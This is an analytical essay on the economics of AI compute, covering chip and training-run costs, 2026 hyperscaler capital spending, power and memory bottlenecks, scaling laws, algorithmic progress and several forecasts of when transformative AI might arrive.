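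Many engineers believe the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2011. At the next step, manufacturers had to print some layers twice, which took more machine time for every wafer. Zvi Or-Bach, a chip entrepreneur, called 28 nanometres "the last node of Moore's Law" in 2014, relying on estimates by the consultant Handel Jones that later transistors would cost slightly more. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented a chart in which the cost of a fixed number of transistors had stayed flat since that generation. Intel had disagreed in 2013, when its manufacturing chief, William Holt, told investors that its cost per transistor would keep falling because density would rise by more than enough to offset the higher cost of each wafer. But Intel's 10-nanometre process, which was part of that forecast, arrived years late.

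Khan and Mann modelled what TSMC would charge for a chip with a fixed number of transistors in each generation.

| Generation | Year | Price of a wafer | Price of the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $1,650 | $2,433 |
| 40 nm | 2009 | $2,274 | $713 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $2,891 | $453 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | $3,984 | $331 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 |

In this model, the price fell by 21% a year until 2011 and by 9% a year from then until 2018, then stopped falling. The 5-nanometre figure is for a process in its first year, when wafers are most expensive, so it may overstate the long-run price.

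NVIDIA's chips provide a rough check on the model. Its 2012 K20X, made at 28 nanometres, had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, and its 2022 H100, made with an improved 5-nanometre process, has about 98 million. Density rose about 7.5-fold while the wafer price in the table rose 5.9-fold, so the cost per transistor fell only about 22% in ten years. This supports the pessimists' view more than Intel's, although a 2022 transistor is also faster and uses less energy.

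Cegłowski's premise that each doubling raises the cost of production was more accurate for 2014 than for earlier decades. If one-off gains such as low-precision arithmetic run out, buyers will pay for nearly every further increase in computing.

### The cost of a training run

The cost of training a model is roughly its total compute divided by one chip's hourly output, multiplied by the hourly rent per chip. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour. The 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used for Grok 4 in 2025 would take about 350 million chip-hours, or $700 million at $2 an hour.

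OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, probably cost about $4.6 million to train (Lohn and Musser, *AI and Compute*, 2022). The price of the largest known run thus rose about 150-fold in five years, or 2.7-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth given in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). A run in 2030 would cost nearly $70 billion at 2.5-fold a year, or about $370 billion at the 3.5-fold rate that Epoch AI later reported for language models.

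Companies also pay for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*).

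### Capital expenditure in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing. The owners of the data centres pay to build them in advance, and that capital expenditure is the best measure of what continued growth costs. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025. After their spring 2026 earnings reports, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

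Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who tracks this spending, collected the later revisions (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*).

| Planned for 2026 ($ billion) | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

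In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed its small reduction to late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Spending has grown much faster than the cash that pays for it. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis of these four companies and Oracle. Their capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

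The autumn earnings reports fit that forecast. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more in the quarter than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest companies together had $62 billion of free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) over the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon's figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

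Investors have filled the gap so far. The same five companies had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares by June, more than double the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). In the third quarter Google's parent company, Alphabet, borrowed another $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of shares (Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026)). But its shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported its results, partly because its search business had slowed. The older businesses that pay for the investment are slowing at Amazon too, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

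### What the revenue covers

A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Google told investors that 65% of its technical spending in the quarter went on servers and networking, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on buildings and their equipment, which last longer. With twenty years for the buildings and an 8% return on the money tied up (on average, half the original outlay), one gigawatt costs this much a year:

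| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking ($24.7 billion over 6 years) | 4.1 |
| Buildings ($13.3 billion over 20 years) | 0.7 |
| Running costs | 0.9 |
| Return to investors | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.2 |

If the companies spent all of 2026's $730 billion this way, they would get about 19 gigawatts and need about $140 billion a year to pay for it. Google and Microsoft, which account for half of the spending, would need about $70 billion of that.

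Their revenue is growing faster than that. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion. Together these gains come to about $105 billion a year. Not all of the money is for AI. Google's figure includes sales of its own chips, and both companies have other costs to cover. Even so, the gains are large enough to make the current level of investment defensible.

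Sceptics now have a weaker case for objecting that much of this revenue comes from AI companies spending their investors' money. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was about $40 billion at a yearly rate, and Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that its revenue had passed a yearly rate of $65 billion. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year, which would exceed its $50 billion computing budget. If these reports are right, customers now pay enough to cover both companies' computing, though perhaps not all their other expenses.

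Meta has gotten less from its investment. The company told investors that its AI product, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse ten times more cost-efficient within a year.

### Three more years at 77%

Revenue may justify what companies spend now but not what they would spend if the growth continued. The table shows spending if it grew by 77% a year from the planned $725 billion. This assumes world output is about $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

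| Year | Capital expenditure ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 1.28 | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 2.27 | 1.7% |
| 2029 | 4.02 | 2.9% |

If the trend continued, four companies would be investing more than a tenth of US output by 2029, and their spending would exceed world output around 2036. The growth rate must therefore fall within ten years, and probably much sooner, because even the 2029 figure depends on several conditions.

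- Customers would have to pay for it. At the yearly cost calculated above, the investment of 2024 to 2029 would need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year. Epoch AI puts the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year, so AI would have to earn the equivalent of nearly 3% of them.
- Investors would have to lend or contribute far more. If cash from operations roughly matches capital expenditure in 2026 and grows by 23% a year, the companies would be short by about $2.7 trillion in 2029 alone.
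- Builders would need power for about 100 gigawatts of new data centres in that one year, at today's price per gigawatt. The total capacity of all American power stations is about 1,200 gigawatts.

The revenue condition is hard to meet, but not absurd if AI can do a modest share of office work. The other two conditions look harder to meet by 2029.

Forecasts for 2027 already imply slower growth in capital expenditure. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely, about 37% more than in 2026. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion, which would leave the companies $163 billion short of cash. All of them plan to spend more next year, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecast growth of just over 40% a year for its cloud business in 2027 and 2028. Capital expenditure can't keep growing nearly twice as fast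 as the revenue it produces.

Leading AI companies could still get more compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would use 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From that point their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

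### Power, packaging and memory

Companies can't get everything a data centre needs at short notice, however much they spend. Epoch AI collected the typical waiting times for electricity in the United States in 2024.

| Needed | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar power plant | Under 2 years |
| Large transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the grid | 5 years |
| Power station above 3 gigawatts | About 5 years |
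| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

The time given for gas plants is probably too short now, because turbine makers have sold much of their output years in advance. The turbine shortage helps explain why Boom wants to sell the core of its supersonic engine as a generator.

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips it powers. Each H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so at $30,000 each, the chips cost about $17,000 per kilowatt. A gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon emissions. In the 2024 study, building and running the plants added only about 20% to the cost of the hardware, rising to 40% by 2030 as chips became cheaper relative to the power they use. AI companies can therefore afford to pay far more than other buyers for electricity, but they can't get a transmission line built in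 two years by paying more.

Advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring, is also a bottleneck in chip production. TSMC does most of this work, and packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the larger concern. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. These companies can get more silicon by outbidding the makers of phone chips, but there are few other buyers to outbid for packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so suppliers have to build new capacity or convert lines that make ordinary memory. A new memory factory usually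 takes two to three years. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI).

These shortages raise prices. The hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, even as newer chips came onto the market. Rents would fall if customers decided their computers were good enough. However, the increase also means that some of the extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more computing.

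### Epoch AI's 2024 study and what has happened since

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
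|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power, linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

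The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, lower precision would halve the power needed again, and the run could last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Few single sites could supply that much, but a company could spread the run across several sites linked by optical fibre.

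The study assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and memory. One developer could devote about a quarter of the world's stock to a single run. In the central case, that share would be 100 million H100 equivalents, enough for 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

Data constrains growth because developers usually enlarge a model and its training text together. Compute grows with the product of the two, so 30 times as much text supports a training run with about 900 times as much compute. The web holds roughly 30 times as much text as the largest training sets of 2024, enough for about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Images and video might supply as much again. The study left out text written by AI models, which might extend the supply further but was hard to assess.

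Delays between chips slow training because the chips must combine their results and adjust the model after each batch of examples. Larger batches reduce the number of adjustments, but only up to a point. In one of the study's examples, the largest possible model would have to train on about 230 million batches in nine months, which leaves a tenth of a second for each. Passing signals between chips would take all of that time, however many chips the company bought.

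Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP was feasible and that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips. It did not try to determine whether companies would pay for that much computation.

So far, companies have spent more than the study's projected growth required. The study cited reports of a $100 billion data centre planned for 2028 as a sign of how serious companies were. Two years later, four companies spent more than twice that amount in a quarter. Grok 4 was also ahead of schedule, using 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while a fourfold yearly rise from the largest training runs of 2024 gives about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> for 2025. From there, the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year to reach the study's figure in 2030.

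Chip production has also outpaced the study's central case. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If sales kept growing through 2029 at the 2.5-fold yearly rate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the stock would exceed 800 million. A quarter of that would be more than 200 million, compared with 100 million in the study.

Power has so far been less of an obstacle than the study expected. It estimated that the best-supplied company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run by 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, though it will need much of that to serve customers. Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that the forecast may be too optimistic. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later projection by Epoch AI that the leading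 AI supercomputer of mid-2030 will need 9 gigawatts. In that projection, power is still the most likely obstacle.

Training runs have not yet reached the scale at which data or delays would limit them. The text on the web alone would support a run 160 times as large as Grok 4's. The study's conclusion has held up for two of its six years, but those were the easier years, when companies could still pay from their own cash and find spare power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found growth to 2030 feasible, and listed a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

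### A cost wall forecast for 2026

Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had predicted a much earlier slowdown. They began with a trend that OpenAI published in 2018, in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, and estimated what a run on that trend would cost at Google's chip rental prices.

If growth had continued, one training run would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by October 2024 as much as a year of the Apollo programme, about $450 billion when scaled to today's national output. In June 2026 it would have cost more than the entire output of the United States. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027.

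They made a similar calculation for the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year and that, by the end of 2025, a single training run would need all of them for three years. The figure of 35 million was about ten times too high, since Epoch AI's figure for NVIDIA, by far the largest seller, is 3.76 million in 2023. But they had noted that even a tenfold error would shift the date by only a year. On the trend they used, the number of chips needed grows more than tenfold in a year.

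Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might have broken already. Had the old trend continued, the largest training run of July 2025 would have used roughly a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. They also expected growth to slow rather than stop, and it slowed from about 11-fold a year to about 4.4-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

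They were less accurate about AI itself, expecting that researchers would have to turn from ever larger models to better methods and specialised systems. Better methods did matter, but developers also kept increasing their compute, and the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold in five years. Exponential growth had slowed but was still fast enough to transform the field.

The 77% growth in capital expenditure likewise can't last, but computing need not plateau when it ends. Suppose world spending on AI chips stayed at its 2026 level and each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, the past rate according to Epoch AI. The total stock of compute would still grow about sixfold by the end of 2030, compared with about fortyfold if sales kept growing at the present rate.

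## How much AI progress depends on more computing

If spending on AI grows more slowly, compute will too. AI progress would then slow but not stop. It could slow by a factor of two or a factor of five, depending largely on whether methods would keep improving without more compute.

### What ten times the compute buys

Researchers describe the effect of compute with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the prediction errors of models trained with different amounts of it. A simple version is

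error = *E* + *kC*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *C* is the training compute, and *k* and *b* are constants. *E* is the error that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The rest of the error is called the reducible error.

If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%.

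Measured exponents for language models tend to be higher than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 from small experiments and cites 0.154 from a larger 2022 study.

| Exponent *b* | Reducible error removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700 times |
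| 0.154 | 30% | 90 times |

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible error falls by the same percentage every year. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces steady rather than accelerating gains. At the recent fivefold growth and an exponent of 0.05, the reducible error falls by about 7.7% a year. If compute grew by only 40% a year, it would fall by about 1.7% a year, about a fifth of the former pace.

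Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do, and other measures follow differently shaped curves as compute grows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that a model's time horizon (the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human) grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. Ten times the compute then makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, so exponential growth in compute gives exponential growth in horizons. But if compute grew more slowly, the rate of progress on either measure would fall by the same proportion.

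### If spending levels off

Training compute grows fivefold each year. Higher spending multiplies it by 3.5 and better hardware by 1.4. If companies spent the same amount on their largest training run every year, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take about seven years instead of the current 17 months.

How fast hardware will improve is uncertain. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, written in 2023, cites a trend of about 26% a year, at which a tenfold increase takes ten years. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023–2025, it takes just under six years. If spending stayed level, compute would therefore contribute to AI progress at between a seventh and a quarter of the present rate. It would stop contributing only if chips also stopped improving.

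A company could delay the slowdown for a while. Whitfill and colleagues put training runs at only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, with most of the rest going to experiments. OpenAI could therefore keep enlarging its training runs by running fewer experiments, but researchers use experiments to find better methods.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If it is threefold, one chip can do what took three chips the year before. Forecasters multiply this factor by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in "effective compute".

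OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores much higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's models and estimates that the compute efficiency of training improves two- to fivefold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress from larger sets of models vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated about threefold a year from 230 models. The researcher Aaron Scher put the rate at twentyfold in 2025, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree on three- to fourfold, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

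There is too little data to settle how much AI progress depends on more computing. An estimate needs each model's training compute, performance and release date, and companies often keep the compute secret. Comparing models released close together can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold a year. Some statistical models also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one of Epoch AI's estimates nine times too high.

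### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to trace to inventions. By the 2024 estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most parts made less than a twofold difference.

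Together, all the changes the researchers tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of neural network used for language before 2017. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test raised the total to about 76 times, which left a further factor of 290 in the overall efficiency gain unexplained.

They attribute most of the gap to the transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM. They found that a transformer's error falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage depends on the size of the training run. The factor of 7.9 applied to models with a high error. At a lower error the gap was 29-fold, and extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a gap of several hundredfold.

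The scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose an old design has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one has 0.06, and they start out equally efficient. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the new design's advantage by

10<sup>(0.06/0.05) − 1</sup> ≈ 1.6

After a millionfold increase it is 16 times as efficient as the old design, though nobody has invented anything in the meantime.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about a fifth of the total gain to the transformer.

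If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what researchers recorded as algorithmic progress came from a few old inventions that became more useful as companies bought more compute. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress too. It would also make new inventions harder to find, because an idea that works only at large scale looks useless in a small experiment.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, but the conclusion concerns training runs of about 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody has checked whether the trend holds between those scales, though the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out models that reason at length before answering.

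Better data is the main rival to more computing as an explanation for AI progress. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small experiment comparing model designs and training text from 2019 with their modern equivalents. Most of the improvement came from the newer text, though they warned against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered.

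Developers could probably keep improving how they filter text during a slowdown in compute. But they also train small models on the output of larger ones, and the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability while using 3% of the compute, but this was possible only because the larger model had already been trained.

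The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take under different assumptions. When spending is level, compute per dollar still grows by 40% a year.

| | Algorithms improve threefold a year today | Algorithms improve tenfold a year today |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows as it does now | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Spending level, algorithms unaffected | 4.8 years | 2.6 years |
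| Spending level, algorithms slow as much as compute | 12 years | 8 years |

A plateau in spending would barely delay AI if algorithms improve quickly and don't depend on compute. But if algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does, every advance would take nearly five times as long.

### Cotra's forecast from the brain

The best-known attempt to forecast a date from such rates is the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and then when a developer would have that much.

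For the first part, Cotra based her estimates on several comparisons with biology. Some started from the calculations a human brain performs and the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn. Another counted the calculations of every animal brain in evolutionary history, nearly all of them in nematode worms. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she left a 10% chance that all these estimates were much too low. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the original forecast as a probability of about 15% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median date of about 2050.

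Few AI forecasters now expect to wait that long. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that most of the model was right but one wrong number made its forecast wrong. Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, and said she had researched this input least. Epoch AI later estimated about 200% a year, or a threefold improvement.

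Actual compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, finds a wider gap, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year against an expected 2.5-fold.

A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate of effective compute matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020. If transformative AI needs 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, effective compute has to grow a trillionfold. That takes 30 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, which gives 2050, and 12 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2032.

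An error in the estimated compute requirement changes the forecast date less when effective compute grows this fast. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error moves the date by about a year. In the slowest case in the table above, where effective compute grows by about 76% a year, the same error moves it by about four years.

The 2025 revision also lowered the requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, on the grounds that AI could probably already automate 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research. With both changes, *Takeoff speeds update* gives a mean date of 2030 for full automation of the economy, or 2035 in its conservative case.

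*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects the method itself, which multiplies rough guesses together. This works when each guess is slightly wrong, because the errors partly cancel. Five guesses each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by a factor of about five. But the other errors won't cancel out a guess that has no connection to the truth, and the post argues the nematode estimate is an obvious example. It also notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from letting the model compute for longer while answering, which Cotra's model didn't include. One reader replied that this soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

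Alexander has the better case on the growth rate. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) cites an audit that roughly supports effective compute growing about tenfold a year up to mid-2026. But he goes too far when he treats a corrected date of about 2030 as support for the whole model. That date matches what many forecasters now expect, but nobody can check the compute requirement until somebody builds the AI.

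Newer forecasting models base their estimates on measured AI performance instead of the brain. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could take over the programming work at a leading company. Time horizons can be observed, but forecasters still have to guess how long a horizon such an AI would need.

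### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) were far more sceptical than Cotra in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They entered their paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Sanders works at OpenAI and previously spent years researching alternatives to the silicon transistor.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions for AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs, and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are met.

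| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry makes enough chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
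| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The lowest probability, for running costs, depends on a very high estimate of how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess of 10<sup>15</sup>. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second cost about $500,000 an hour. They expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. For AI to cost $25 an hour after that improvement, it would have to need 200 to 2,000 times less computing than they assume the brain does.

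They don't rule that out. They give an 80% chance that AI's computing needs fall within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. With a bell curve of that width, the chance that AI needs little enough computing is 14% to 23%, close to their estimate of 16%.

With Carlsmith's figure, the computing would already cost about $5 an hour, and the same bell curve gives about 80%. This change alone raises the final answer from 0.4% to 2%. If cheaper AI also raises the chance of having enough chips and power to 95%, the final answer is about 4%. So the pessimism about hardware is questionable, but the probability is still low without it.

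The rest of the pessimism comes from multiplying so many probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their ten average 58%. If they averaged 80%, the combined probability would be 11%, and it is hard to know whether the chance of building good robots after inventing human-level AI, for example, is 60% or 80%.

The calculation is valid only if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. An AI that learns faster than people and costs less would presumably help design robots, chip factories and power stations, so those steps should become much more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, and they did assume faster construction than today. But 60% for robots and 46% for chips and power still look low if such an AI exists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also reasonably consider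 that success could make later steps less likely, since it might provoke regulation or war.

Their definition of AI requires it to do physical work, and to be cheap and in wide use by 2043. An AI that surpassed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence about the chance of AI that matches people at mental work alone, which is what many forecasters mean by AGI.

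### Time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues asked a narrower question: if compute grows more slowly, how much later will AI reach a given time horizon? They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. Using growth rates on a logarithmic scale, their estimates combine to

growth in horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth in compute

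The 0.454 is the effect of effective compute on the horizon, and the 0.95 is the algorithmic progress that comes with each unit of growth in compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of horizons. If spending levelled off and compute grew only because chips got cheaper, horizons would take well over two years to double, compared with seven months in 2019–2025.

One projection bases future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than on trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require would happen after growth slows.

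They checked the 0.454 figure by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where only the compute changes and the methods stay the same. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot but levelled off slightly at the highest compute. If that levelling off is real, the delays grow, and AI would reach week-long tasks seven years late rather than two.

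The assumption that algorithmic progress depends only on compute has only a small effect on the result. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by 45% rather than 50%. But they assumed that AI would not take over AI research and speed it up.

They also assumed that horizons had grown at a constant rate. Alexander notes that growth sped up around 2024, when models began to use much more compute while answering. The study's compute figures exclude this use, so horizons can grow faster for reasons its model doesn't cover, at least for a time. The projected delays are more credible as a comparison between two paths of compute than as predictions of specific dates.

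### Soon or much later

These models suggest that if AI doesn't arrive during the current surge in compute, it will probably arrive much later. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* predicts that the slowdown will come between 2028 and 2031, when the industry will have to build new chip factories and will run out of data.

We can test the argument with a simple model. We assume that human-level AI needs between one and a trillion times today's effective compute, and that each tenfold increase in that range is equally likely to be the one that reaches it. We also assume that compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold until the end of 2030, when spending levels off.

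| After 2030 | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance added each later year | Reaches 50% | Reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 39% | 10% | 2032 | 2034 |
| Spending level, algorithms unaffected | 39% | 5% | 2033 | 2037 |
| Spending level, algorithms slow as much as compute | 39% | 2% | 2036 | 2048 |

The arbitrary range affects the probabilities but not the pattern. The chance of AI arriving in a given year is highest while compute is growing rapidly. After that, the wait depends mostly on whether algorithms need more compute. If they don't, the date by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving moves by only about a year. If they do, there is a 25% chance that AI won't arrive until 2048 or later.

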